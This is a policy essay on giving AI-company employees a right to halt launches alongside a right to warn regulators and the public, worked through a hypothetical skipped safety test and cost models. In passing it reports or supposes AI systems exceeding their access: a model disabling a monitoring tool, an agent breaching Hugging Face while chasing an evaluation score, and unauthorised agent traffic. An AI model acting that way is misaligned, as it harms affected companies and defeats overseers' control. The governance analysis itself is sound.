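OpenAI and Anthropic both protect some refusals. OpenAI forbids retaliation against someone for "refusing to participate in misconduct". If the engineer's colleague skipped the test deliberately, she can cite this rule when she declines to switch on the model. If he forgot, she may be on weaker ground, because OpenAI does not give the same explicit protection to people who refuse work over an AI safety concern. Anthropic protects people who refuse to take part in a suspected RSP violation. This fits her case better, because she only needs to suspect a violation, even if nobody meant any harm. At either company, a colleague could still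 switch the model on if she refused.

Only executives and, at some companies, directors can halt work. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can override. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives information about these decisions and may reverse them or require a different course. In its recommendations for 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the advisory group. Even if OpenAI agreed, only the group would gain the power to halt work, and an engineer would still have to persuade its members to use it. OpenAI does let employees see summaries of the group's test results and recommendations, within the limits of confidentiality, which might help an engineer show that a test is missing.

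At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, and the institute found it unclear whether the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust could veto their decision. However, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that the company's models add little to the risk competitors already create. No employee outside this small group has a say.

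Other companies' arrangements are vaguer. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the company's April 2026 framework does not specify what power the directors have over development and release. The institute found no oversight body in xAI's August 2025 framework and no procedure that connects dangerous test results to release decisions.

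The frameworks also matter to employees who have no formal power, because they can report noncompliance only if someone has broken a rule. In July 2026 the institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines. Anthropic, for example, now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has replaced some firm commitments with public goals. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with the industry-wide recommendations and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

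One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But the change may also leave Anthropic's staff with less recourse. The company's published reporting channel and its protection for refusal both apply to RSP violations, and missing a public goal may not be a violation. An employee who sees the company miss one may therefore be unable to use either.

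## The view that one power makes the other unnecessary

The largest AI companies give their employees some freedom to warn outsiders but no power to halt work. The lack of that power would matter less if a warning could achieve the same result as a halt. People might also argue the reverse, that an employee who can get a problem fixed inside the company, ideally by stopping the work, has no reason to tell anyone outside. Hardly anyone defends either position without qualification, but both help explain what campaigners have asked for and what companies have offered.

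### Exit, voice and halting

The usual framework for sorting these options comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about what people do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving at once and so gives voice a chance to work. Voice ranges from "faint grumbling to violent protest", a phrase of Hirschman's quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*. He was writing mainly about customers, members and citizens. *Employee Voice Before Hirschman* credits Freeman and Medoff with first extending his theory, in 1984, and others have since applied it widely to employees.

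Most of what the engineer with the skipped test can do fits the scheme of exit and voice. Internal reports and external disclosures are both voice, directed at different listeners. Refusing a task is a partial exit. Resigning is a full exit, and people sometimes combine it with voice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years on pre-training (the main stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and posted his resignation letter on X. It drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

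People who leave quietly have much less effect. Hirschman (1980) pointed out that exit may not even reveal that anyone is unhappy. If dissatisfied customers circulate among equally unsatisfactory suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Researchers move between AI companies in much the same way, so a company that loses one worried researcher to a rival and hires another from that rival in the same month may not notice that either was worried.

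Halting a launch doesn't fit well as either exit or complaint. An employee who does it stays in her job, and she does more than complain, because the launch stops whether or not she persuades anybody.

The closest parallel to a halt in the literature on dissent is sabotage. *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an interview study of dissenting employees, records cases where people actively thwarted policies they disliked. A halt has the same immediate effect, except that the employee acts openly and with the company's permission. Hirschman's own essay contains a more respectable parallel. He argued that when a firm merges with its supplier, complaints between them become routine, with an established way of settling disputes the two sides cannot resolve. A right to halt work would add the rule that work stops until there is a ruling. Anyone who thinks a warning can replace a halt has to explain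 what would stop the work in the meantime.

### Warnings instead of halts

The case for relying on warnings is that one employee usually sees only part of the situation. The engineer knows that there is no record of the test, but she may not know that another team ran an equivalent one last week, or that someone has already limited the launch to ten users. If she halts the launch, she acts only on what she knows, while a warning passes that information to people who can combine it with what others know. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, his commentary on the letter he signed, Saunders wanted concerns to go simultaneously to every director, a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, and a technically expert government body. Someone without a conflict of interest would then judge them, and a real danger would be missed only if several people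 misjudged the same evidence.

A mistaken warning also costs much less than a mistaken halt. Suppose a night's delay costs the company $2 million, and the engineer thinks there is a one in fifty chance that the missing test would have exposed a serious problem. Halting is worth it only if it would prevent more than $100 million of harm if the problem is real. A mistaken confidential warning stops no work. If it takes up $20,000 of other people's time, warning is worth it whenever it would prevent more than $1 million of harm. On these invented figures, she should warn in many cases where she should not halt, and a company could sensibly let every employee warn while trusting very few to halt work.

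The case is strongest for risks that the top of the company has approved, because a chief executive who has already accepted a risk can override an internal halt but cannot override a senator or a newspaper. This supports the claim in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that, when AI companies lack effective government oversight, their employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* quotes a letter on behalf of OpenAI whistleblowers that likewise put employees "in the best position to detect and warn". Transformer adds that whistleblowers are probably the only way for outsiders to learn whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards, and that many dangers could arise before release, when there are no customers to notice them.

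A warning can also reach beyond one company, whereas the engineer's halt would leave every rival's model running. After Coxon said publicly that he feared the technology could escape human control, American lawmakers called for new rules, as Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported, and three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same bill. A halt inside Anthropic could not have done that, but a bill alone does not switch off a model.

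No prominent participant in the debate seems to have said outright that a right to warn makes a right to halt work unnecessary. The signatories of the 2024 letter left out halting but did not reject it. The view is mostly implicit in where people have put their effort. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter and sets out possible elements of whistleblower protection. Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) valued such protection as an early warning system, though several doubted that it works in practice, given how employers in other industries have retaliated.

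An early warning helps only if someone can respond in time, and a regulator would open the engineer's message about nine hours after the launch. Saunders' own example of a good process gives the company 30 days to reply. If the model tries to get around limits on its access, it could copy passwords or disable a monitoring tool before anyone outside the company reads the warning. In the invented example, if a warning has one chance in ten of stopping the launch before the harm, it is worth sending when the harm would exceed $10 million. That is still far below the bar for halting. At one chance in a thousand, the harm would have to exceed $1 billion, ten times the bar for a halt.

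Warnings can be more useful against slower harms. If a model makes unfair decisions about loan applicants, the damage builds up over months, and a warning in the second week could prevent most of it. Consistent with this, some of the surveyed experts thought whistleblower protection might work particularly well against bias, discrimination and misinformation.

The letter's premise is that oversight is weak, but a government too weak to find out what a company is doing may also be too weak to act when an employee tells it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that a reporting programme works better with adequate staff and money, and with rewards, anonymity, protection and advice for the people who come forward. A well-staffed office would still need the power to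 act on reports. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately across the industry and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. These employees want a way to slow AI development, but they want governments to control it.

The case for relying on warnings would hold if a regulator could order a company, at a few hours' notice, to keep a model off. The engineer's warning would then be enough only because someone outside the company could stop the work.

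### Internal powers instead of warnings

Companies have three main reasons for wanting concerns to stay inside. The first is context. A journalist with one leaked message could hardly tell whether the missing test was redundant, and OpenAI steers safety concerns towards ordinary working discussions for much the same reason. Hirschman's essay gives this some support. He thought voice was most valuable where producers do not yet know how to make a good product, because a detailed complaint teaches them something that a silent departure cannot. His example was day care for children, but AI safety testing fits fairly well, since developers are still working out which tests matter.

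But some of the relevant knowledge is held outside the company. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that safety staff see risks first but rely on outside experts to work out what to do about them, and asked the company to let employees raise concerns "both internally and externally". OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers say they worked within the norms of the time and that some of the rules were still being written. The argument about outside expertise doesn't depend on whether the dismissals were justified.

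Secrecy is the second reason. Achiam, the OpenAI employee who objected to the letter, wrote that disclosing confidential information from leading AI companies "can be outright dangerous", even with good intentions (quoted by Mowshowitz). An account of exactly how a model got around its access limits might help someone reproduce the method. But this concern applies to less information than companies tend to imply. Saunders defines trade secrets as information about how a system works that a rival could use to copy it. He counts internal discussions, and safety measures that give no competitive advantage, as confidential information but not trade secrets. By his definition, the fact that a colleague skipped a test is not a trade secret, though a company could insist on a broader definition.

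The third reason is speed, since a manager can fix a problem before a regulator would hear about it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that many important issues come to light because "someone shared a concern early". Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that well-built internal systems catch risks early and can keep small problems from growing into crises.

A halt right would make this case much stronger, because the engineer could stop the work at five past six without revealing any secrets outside the company, whereas a newspaper story might not stop it at all. It would also remove a common motive for leaking. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before they approached the press or legislators. Reporters mostly meet people whom those channels failed, so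 this is poor evidence of how often the channels fail, but it suggests that few people go to the press first.

No company can hold this view in full, because none grants employees the right to halt work. Their policies imply a weaker version, in which internal reports, with regulators as a fallback, make public warnings unnecessary. xAI's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, lets employees report noncompliance anonymously inside the company and protects them when they tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". Together, these terms suggest that a skipped test is an internal matter unless the danger is imminent, though xAI does not put it that way. Saunders accepts a conditional version, writing that employees should never need to go public with confidential information if the other processes are fair and responsive.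 AIWI rejects the substitution, and its *Call on AI Companies* describes internal systems and legal protection as layers that should each be as strong as possible.

Company leaders sometimes stop work without an outsider telling them to. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, forced OpenAI to pause its model training. An AI system caused the breach while autonomously trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. This is modest support for trusting leaders, because they paused after another company had already been harmed.

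Whether a halt right would be enough for the engineer depends on why her colleague skipped the test. If he forgot, her halt works. The reviewer checks the log, somebody runs the test in the morning, and the launch slips by a day. Calling a journalist would only have added embarrassment. But perhaps the head of the launch, who also reviews halts, told him to skip the test to keep to the date. The head of the launch overrides her halt at seven, and the model goes live at midnight as planned. She has used the strongest power the company gives her, and the only other people who know about the danger are those who chose to accept it.

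She could halt the next launch too, but her objections may carry less weight each time. Hirschman's book describes how colleagues found it easy to discount a dissenting adviser whom they heard from at regular intervals. He also suspected managers of encouraging whichever reaction threatens their own position least, and a halt that they can override in private threatens them less than a story in the press. And if the halt right covered only breaches of the safety framework, the company could remove her grounds for a halt by dropping the test from the framework. Only an outsider could then object that the rule had become too weak.

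A board committee would be a better reviewer than the head of the launch, though the directors may have approved the schedule themselves. Someone from an independent organisation would be better still, because he could refuse the chief executive without risking his job. But when the engineer explains the skipped test to him, she is disclosing a risk outside the company, which her right to halt work was supposed to make unnecessary.

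## The view that the right to warn backs up the halt right

When the head of the launch overrides the engineer's halt, he faces no consequences if nobody outside the company finds out. Supporters of a third view think the right to warn can change that. A halt gains time, and the prospect that an employee will tell outsiders about an override gives managers a reason to respect the halt. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar lesson from research on regulation, that a warning has little force if the people who receive it know that nothing stronger will follow. The paper is about outside supervisors of AI companies, but the reasoning applies equally well to an engineer and her manager.

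### When a manager would override a halt

The argument fits into a short calculation. Let H be what the company loses by honouring the halt and waiting for the review. Let D be what it loses if outsiders learn that it overrode the halt, for example through lawsuits and lost customers, and let p be the chance that they learn of it. A manager who cares only about these costs overrides the halt when

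H > p × D

and honours it when p × D is larger. The break-even chance of disclosure is therefore H divided by D.

Suppose again that a night's delay costs $2 million, but that this review takes ten nights, so H is $20 million. If D is $200 million, the break-even chance of disclosure is 10%. A manager who puts the chance at 5% expects an override to cost $10 million and save $20 million, so he overrides the halt. At 15% he expects it to cost $30 million, so he honours the halt. This works even if the engineer never contacts anyone outside the company, as long as the manager believes that she might.

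The length of the review matters as much as the threat. If the reviewer can finish in one night, H falls to $2 million and the break-even chance to 1%. A company that reviews halts quickly therefore needs much less outside pressure to make its managers respect them.

Fear of retaliation lowers p. Suppose the chance of disclosure would be 15% if nobody at the company had anything to fear, and that fear prevents two out of three of those disclosures. The chance falls to 5%, and the manager who would have honoured the halt now overrides it, although the danger is the same. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation held people back in over 40% of their 30 cases. They studied only people who eventually reported, so they probably understate how often fear keeps people silent. Uncertain law has the same effect. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First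 Try* gives the example of an employee who foresaw the breach at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee for warning a government body beforehand, and a manager can find this out as easily as an employee can.

A halt may also raise p by itself, because more people learn of the problem. If six people know about an override, and each independently has a 3% chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 17%. But colleagues don't decide independently, and some have reasons to keep quiet, as does the one of these six who skipped the test. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models hospital staff in Britain's National Health Service and shows that colleagues who believe a report may still not support it, because giving evidence exposes their own conduct to scrutiny.

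Ercole's fuller version of the calculation above shows when managers reject a report. They reject it when acting on it would cost more than the sum of three benefits: the credit they expect for acting on a genuine report, the future harm they would prevent, and the liability they would avoid if the rejection later came to light. That liability counts only in proportion to the chance of exposure, so heavier penalties achieve little where exposure is unlikely. In the invented example, if p were 1%, D would have to exceed $2 billion before the manager honoured the halt. Delay also weakens the threat, especially for managers who expect to move on. If the manager counts a scandal that may break in two years at half its cost, the expected cost to him of even a 15% chance of disclosure is only $15 million, and he overrides the halt.

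The simple calculation omits that many managers care about safety and would honour a halt they thought justified even if nobody could ever find out. It also omits the money that the hazard itself may cost the company. A one in fifty chance of the model doing $600 million of damage that the company must pay for adds $12 million to the expected cost of an override. A manager who faces only a 5% chance of disclosure would then honour the halt, because the expected costs of disclosure and damage total $22 million. Harm to strangers that the company never pays for would not affect his calculation.

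Mistaken halts make the case for a strong threat less clear. If the colleague ran the test on Tuesday and forgot to log it, the manager is right to override, and a disclosure would probably cost much less than $200 million because the company could produce the results. But a manager who is afraid of headlines might still honour a halt he knows is mistaken. Raising p makes managers more cautious about overriding any halt, whether it is justified or not.

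Nobody seems to have measured p or D at an AI company. The closest general support comes from whistleblower advocates. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2018) reports their argument that organisations monitor themselves more when they know someone may expose them.

### What an override adds to a warning

The two rights also support each other for a reason unrelated to fear. Without a halt right, a launch can go ahead without anybody deciding to ignore the engineer, for instance because her manager is on a plane. She then cannot tell whether the company's process has failed or just hasn't finished. With a halt right, the model stays off until somebody acts to lift the halt, and the company can require that person to record his name, the time and his reasons.

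A record of this kind could supply a definition of when "other processes have failed", which the letter's fourth principle lacks. The company could state in its policy that the internal process has failed if somebody overrides a halt against the reviewer's advice, or if the deadline for a review passes without a written decision. An employee would then know when she may go further. At first, an override could entitle her only to take the matter to the next recipient, who would look at the reasons before anyone went to a newspaper.

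Other industries already use parts of this arrangement. US rules for offshore oil and gas, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, give everyone on a platform the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority decides that the danger is absent or over, and someone must record that decision in writing. The rules also require operators to have procedures for reporting unsafe conditions to the regulator, which investigates when a report contains enough credible information. A signed decision to override a halt would help a worker meet that standard. But the stop-work rule does not require the operator to send the regulator its decision to resume, so someone still has to report it.

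US securities law removes that last step for some financial misconduct. If an auditor finds illegal acts and the company's management and board fail to correct them, the auditor reports its conclusions to the board. The company must then notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within one business day (OpenJurist, *15 USC 78j1*). If it does not, the auditor must send the report to the SEC (SEC 1997). The comparison with AI is imperfect, because auditors look for illegal acts and skipping a safety test may be legal. But the statute shows that a law can require that outsiders be told when a company fails to fix a problem, without relying on an employee to risk telling them.

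AI companies already keep some records. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's promise to document what its Safety Advisory Group decides and why. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a record that names whoever overrode a warning. That person would then bear some of the consequences of a bad override, whereas D in the calculation falls mostly on the company. The record would also protect a careful manager, who could defend a decision that turned out badly if he had answered the warning in writing with sensible reasons.

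The record could also ease the dispute over trade secrets. It would only have to state which required test has no result, who decided to go ahead and why, none of which is a trade secret under Saunders' definition. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that classification should apply to a record's content but never to the fact that it exists.

### From a halt to a public warning

Fitting these pieces together gives a sequence of five steps.

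1. An employee halts the work for a limited time.
2. Someone outside the team doing the work reviews the halt and gives a written decision by a fixed deadline. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the halt stays in place.
3. Anyone who overrides the halt signs the decision, and the company automatically notifies the board and an independent body.
4. The employee may report the override to a public authority, with protection against retaliation.
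5. She may warn the public if the authority does not respond by its own deadline, or if the danger cannot wait for it.

Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this for AI companies, but several proposals contain parts of it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes closest to the first two steps. It imagines the US government taking over development of AI that matches human abilities. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through a single duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would justify the pause in writing within the hour, and a credible threat would reach the board within several more hours. For ordinary dissent, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a surrogate who speaks for an anonymous employee, which might also solve the problem of checking an anonymous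 halt.

Hastings-Woodhouse requires more senior approval the longer a pause lasts, because an insider could use false safety concerns to sabotage the project. A pause can therefore lapse if nobody senior agrees to extend it. Without an extension, a one-hour pause that the engineer called at six would end long before midnight. Keeping the halt in place until someone decides would protect her better, but it would also give more power to a saboteur or to someone who is mistaken.

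For the third step, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies publish who has the power to stop work, who can override a stop and which body must be told of an override. Concerns would go from a named senior person to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the power to stop work to an outside supervisor, though they want protection for any employee who refuses. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend that companies share employees' concerns with directors every quarter and ideally let employees report straight to the board. Directors would need to hear of an override much sooner than a quarterly report would allow.

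The fourth step needs an authority that can handle the reports it receives. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, suggests a government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, and argues that companies would also benefit because their secrets would be less likely to leak. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment, proposes that companies and governments prepare disaster plans that a whistleblower's report could activate. The fifth step has the least support in the United States. Ganz and Koch say international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction, but they advise against asking American legislators for this protection because it would be unprecedented there.

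### The skipped test, hour by hour

Most halts would presumably end early. If a colleague finds Tuesday's log at half past seven, the engineer withdraws her halt and the model launches at midnight as planned. If nobody finds a log and the head of the launch accepts the review, the team runs the test overnight and the launch is delayed until the morning. The later steps matter only if he insists on going ahead. In that case, the evening might run as follows.

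| Time | What happens | The model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pm | The engineer finds no record of the test and halts the launch through the duty officer. | Off |
| 7 pm | She sends half a page on which test is missing and where she looked for it. | Off |
| 8.30 pm | The reviewer rules that the test must run first, which will take until 9 am. | Off |
| 9 pm | The head of the launch overrides the halt in writing because he thinks an older test covers the same risk. The company notifies the board's safety committee and the independent body. | Off |
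| Midnight | The planned launch time passes, because the override has not yet taken effect. | Off |
| 9 am | The independent body questions him and the engineer. | Off |
| 1 pm | It tells the committee that the older test covered a different kind of access. | Off |
| 6 pm | The committee upholds the override anyway and gives its reasons. | On |
| 6.30 pm | The engineer sends the override and the committee's reasons to a public authority. | On |

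It matters a lot that the override takes effect only after the committee has replied. Otherwise the model would be running at midnight, nine hours before anyone independent looked at the question. But the rule delays the work by a day each time a manager overrides a halt, even when the manager is right to do so. A company might reasonably apply the rule only to work that would be hard to undo, such as giving a model access to its servers, and let other overrides take effect immediately.

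The automatic notice would put some pressure on the head of the launch even without that rule. A leak to the press would do more damage but is unlikely, whereas the notice is certain to go out, and he would then have to explain himself to the directors. A manager who would accept a 5% chance of a scandal might not want that conversation to save one night.

### Whether the sequence would delay warnings

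A company could turn every step into a reason for the engineer to wait. The reviewer might ask for more time, the board might ask for a second opinion, and her lawyer might tell her that she loses her protection if she skips a stage. Official deadlines can also be long. Ganz and Koch cite EU rules that give an authority seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. If the engineer had to wait for that feedback, the model could have been running for three months before she warned the public.

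Delay can also be unintentional. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in its internal tests, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues they did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. A sequence that begins with a halt cannot start until someone sees a reason to call one.

The sequence would be a step backwards if it stopped employees from going straight to an authority. OpenAI's policy already lets them do so, and half of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied made their first report to an outsider. A sensible version would therefore restrict only the public release of confidential information. The engineer could call a regulator at five past six, before any review, and the later steps would give her better evidence to send. Employees could also publish criticism that reveals no confidential information without waiting.

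The employee must also be able to move on if the reviewer or the committee misses a deadline, because the process has then failed. She should be able to skip a stage if its reviewer approved the conduct she is complaining about, or if the danger is imminent. The EU's rules on public disclosure contain similar exceptions. The sequence would reduce her uncertainty but not remove it, because somebody would still have to judge whether a danger was imminent, and she could lose her protection if she got this wrong.

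### Whether companies would keep the right

Companies might resent a halt right backed by the threat of exposure. They would be granting a power they don't have to grant, and each use of it might produce a signed document that embarrasses them. Their lawyers would also worry that courts can order companies to hand over records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, mentions that a federal court made Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. The study recommends that evaluators take serious findings to a senior safety employee and then to the board. It also considers reports to government in exceptional cases, but it warns that this possibility may make companies less willing to take part.

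A company that regretted its halt right could make it useless without abolishing it, by limiting it to breaches of a rule that nobody breaks or by appointing reviewers who always side with the launch team. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same danger for their outside supervisor, whose power to stop work would be useless if the company wrote the list of triggers so that none ever applied. They want companies to report how many stops people have made or tested, and how many decisions changed after a challenge. A company with several hundred launches and no successful challenges would then at least have to explain why.

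A company might accept the bargain because it removes a common motive for leaking and gives the company written overrides to show a regulator when an employee's complaint is mistaken. Whether these advantages outweigh the embarrassment of a bad override probably depends on how often its managers expect to make one, and the right would matter most at companies that expect to make many.

BSEE's rule *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) gave offshore platform workers the authority to stop work and set requirements for reporting unsafe conditions, so an operator cannot drop one because it dislikes the other. AI companies have made only voluntary commitments on halting, and several have weakened pledges to pause their own work. A company that has only promised a halt right could withdraw it after a newspaper first reports that the company overrode a halt.

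## The view that outside disclosure weakens internal halts

A newspaper story about an overridden halt can leave the next engineer worse off, even if the story is accurate and the public is glad to have read it. Managers who have read their own emails in the press tend to take precautions, such as letting fewer people see test results. Staff stop putting their doubts in writing. The manager who receives the next halt suspects that a reporter already has a copy, and executives who were considering a halt right drop the idea. An employee can stop dangerous work only if she can see it and her colleagues will talk to her about it, so each leak may make later halts harder. Companies usually make this argument to defend confidentiality in general, because they have no halt rights.

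### Who can see the problem

Suppose 50 people can open the test log for a new model, and each independently has a 5% chance of noticing a hazard in it. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If a journalist obtains part of the log and the company responds by cutting access to ten people, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Everyone who had the right to halt the launch still has it, but the 40 people who lost access can no longer check the log for a reason to use it.

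A company might shorten the list of people who can read the log to reduce the risk of leaks. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking something from the log in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 readers and 10% with ten. Shortening the list removes about three quarters of that risk, but also more than half of the chance of catching the hazard. A manager might think that a good trade, particularly if strangers would bear much of the harm from an accident.

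Real people do not notice hazards independently, though, because everyone who reads the same summary misses what it leaves out. Suppose half of all hazards leave no trace in the log, and each reader has a 10% chance of noticing any of the rest. Each person's overall chance is still 5%, but 50 readers now catch only 50% of hazards and ten readers catch 33%. Shortening the list then lowers the share of hazards caught by 17 percentage points instead of 52. People may also look less carefully when they assume someone else already has. If that cut each person's chance to 2%, 50 independent readers would catch a hazard 64% of the time.

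A company also doesn't pick its ten readers at random, and which people it keeps can matter more than how many. If it keeps ten safety testers who each have a 15% chance of noticing the hazard, at least one will notice it 80% of the time, not much worse than the original 50. If it keeps ten members of the launch team, who want to meet the launch date and may have skipped the test themselves, each might have a 1% chance, and at least one would notice it 10% of the time.

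*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that for years, anyone who could open OpenAI's code could also see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in one place and much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work, and that it already held much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores.

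But the reported reason for concern was espionage. Employees feared that foreign governments could easily obtain the technology, and in October 2026 federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AI agents have added to the problem, because they can sift through a mass of code that might once have deterred an intruder. Staff also pushed for tighter security, taking their complaints to top leaders and the board. So OpenAI would have had good reason to shorten its access lists even if no employee had ever spoken to a reporter, and the engineer who lost access would not get it back by promising never to leak.

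A company could also avoid much of the loss by showing the tests' methods and findings to ten people and leaving a bare list of required tests and completion dates open to all 50. The engineer can call a halt knowing only that a required test has no result. If half of hazards are gaps in the list and half appear only in the findings, someone would notice a hazard 66% of the time on the original assumptions. A leak of the list would embarrass the company, but it wouldn't help a rival copy the model.

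### What colleagues tell each other

Many halts should end when someone answers a simple question. For example, an engineer halts work to ask whether anyone ran a test, and a colleague says that he did or admits that he forgot. If he thinks his reply may appear in a newspaper, he has a reason to say only that he will look into it, or to call a lawyer before answering.

This would make halts more expensive. Suppose eight in ten halts end the same evening because somebody gives a straight answer, and each of the others costs the company the $2 million assumed earlier for a lost night. The average halt then costs $400,000. If only four in ten end the same evening, the average rises to $1.2 million, which may be too much for a company that would have accepted $400,000. Fear would also make halts rarer. If half of the people who notice a hazard keep quiet about it, the ten readers of the log would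 raise it only 22% of the time.

Employees can damage trust without warning anybody of a danger. Saunders gave examples of how staff might misuse the letter's principles. In one, an employee puts intellectual property unrelated to any concern into a whistleblowing form, hoping that someone will leak it. In another, a company encourages frank public posts about its safety work, and an employee uses them to complain about her manager. Colleagues who saw either happen would probably be more careful about what they said in front of that person.

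Some of the best testimony for this view comes from people who want AI companies to be more open. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a dispute over a leak to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues, whom OpenAI dismissed a month later, denied being the source. They wrote that the article "undermined our own work" on getting companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. By their account, publicity about a safety problem made it harder to solve, though they did not explain how and had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from the leak.

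The dismissals fit two explanations of why colleagues go quiet. OpenAI accused the three of "breaking the trust essential to our work", and they replied that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Fewer leaks would help if employees fear being quoted by one another, but stronger protection for people who speak would help more if they fear the company. Either fear can also push conversations into private channels. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) concerns messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. If someone raises a doubt only there, the engineer will have no record of it to check.

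A public warning does not always silence colleagues. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", a senior colleague publicly agreed, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026). But admitting a fear that many people share is easier than admitting that you skipped a test, and a senior employee has less to lose than most.

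### What managers expect a halt to lead to

A manager who expects every halt to end in the press will treat an engineer's halt as a publicity problem. He may call the lawyers and start a file on her conduct before anyone has looked for the relevant log. An employee who uses only internal channels can come under similar suspicion. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* named Leopold Aschenbrenner as one of two researchers whom OpenAI had fired. By his account, summarised by Mowshowitz, the company looked for a reason to dismiss him after he sent the board his memo on security, and the supposed leak contained only information that was already public.

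Executives may prefer not to give employees the power to halt work at all. According to Transformer, they "rightly fear" that support for whistleblowers could make their companies unmanageable, or give staff cover to release trade secrets. A right to halt work would worry these executives more than a hotline, because it stops work and may leave a signed record of their decision to restart it. OpenAI also presents secrecy as a public duty. In November 2026 its spokeswoman Elana Widmann called protecting its technology, data and people a matter of national importance.

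*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concedes much of this view in its third and fourth principles, which protect trade secrets and have employees raise concerns through an adequate process, where one exists, before publishing anything confidential. The remaining dispute is mostly about confidential information that would be of little use to a rival, such as the fact that someone skipped a test.

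Saunders proposed a compromise for some of that information. The independent organisation that receives concerns would have to keep them confidential, but it could announce that it had received several about a particular issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. This would warn the public without publishing the company's log or what the engineer's colleague said. However, the company could not publicly answer the evidence behind the criticism, and some executives might dislike that even more than a leak.

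A promise of silence would probably not persuade executives to grant a halt right. OpenAI's exit agreements kept nearly all of its former staff quiet until May 2024, yet the company is not known to have given its engineers the power to stop a launch during that time. It now tells employees that they may go to outside authorities without notifying it first. It has therefore already accepted some of the exposure that a halt right is supposed to bring, but it still hasn't granted one.

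### What studies of hotlines found

If strong internal powers led to more outside complaints, executives would have a good reason to keep those powers weak. The closest large body of evidence concerns hotlines, which let employees report problems but not stop work. Stephen Stubben and Welch analysed anonymised reports that employees of public companies made between 2004 and 2017. The reports came from NAVEX, which sells hotline systems, including the one Anthropic uses.

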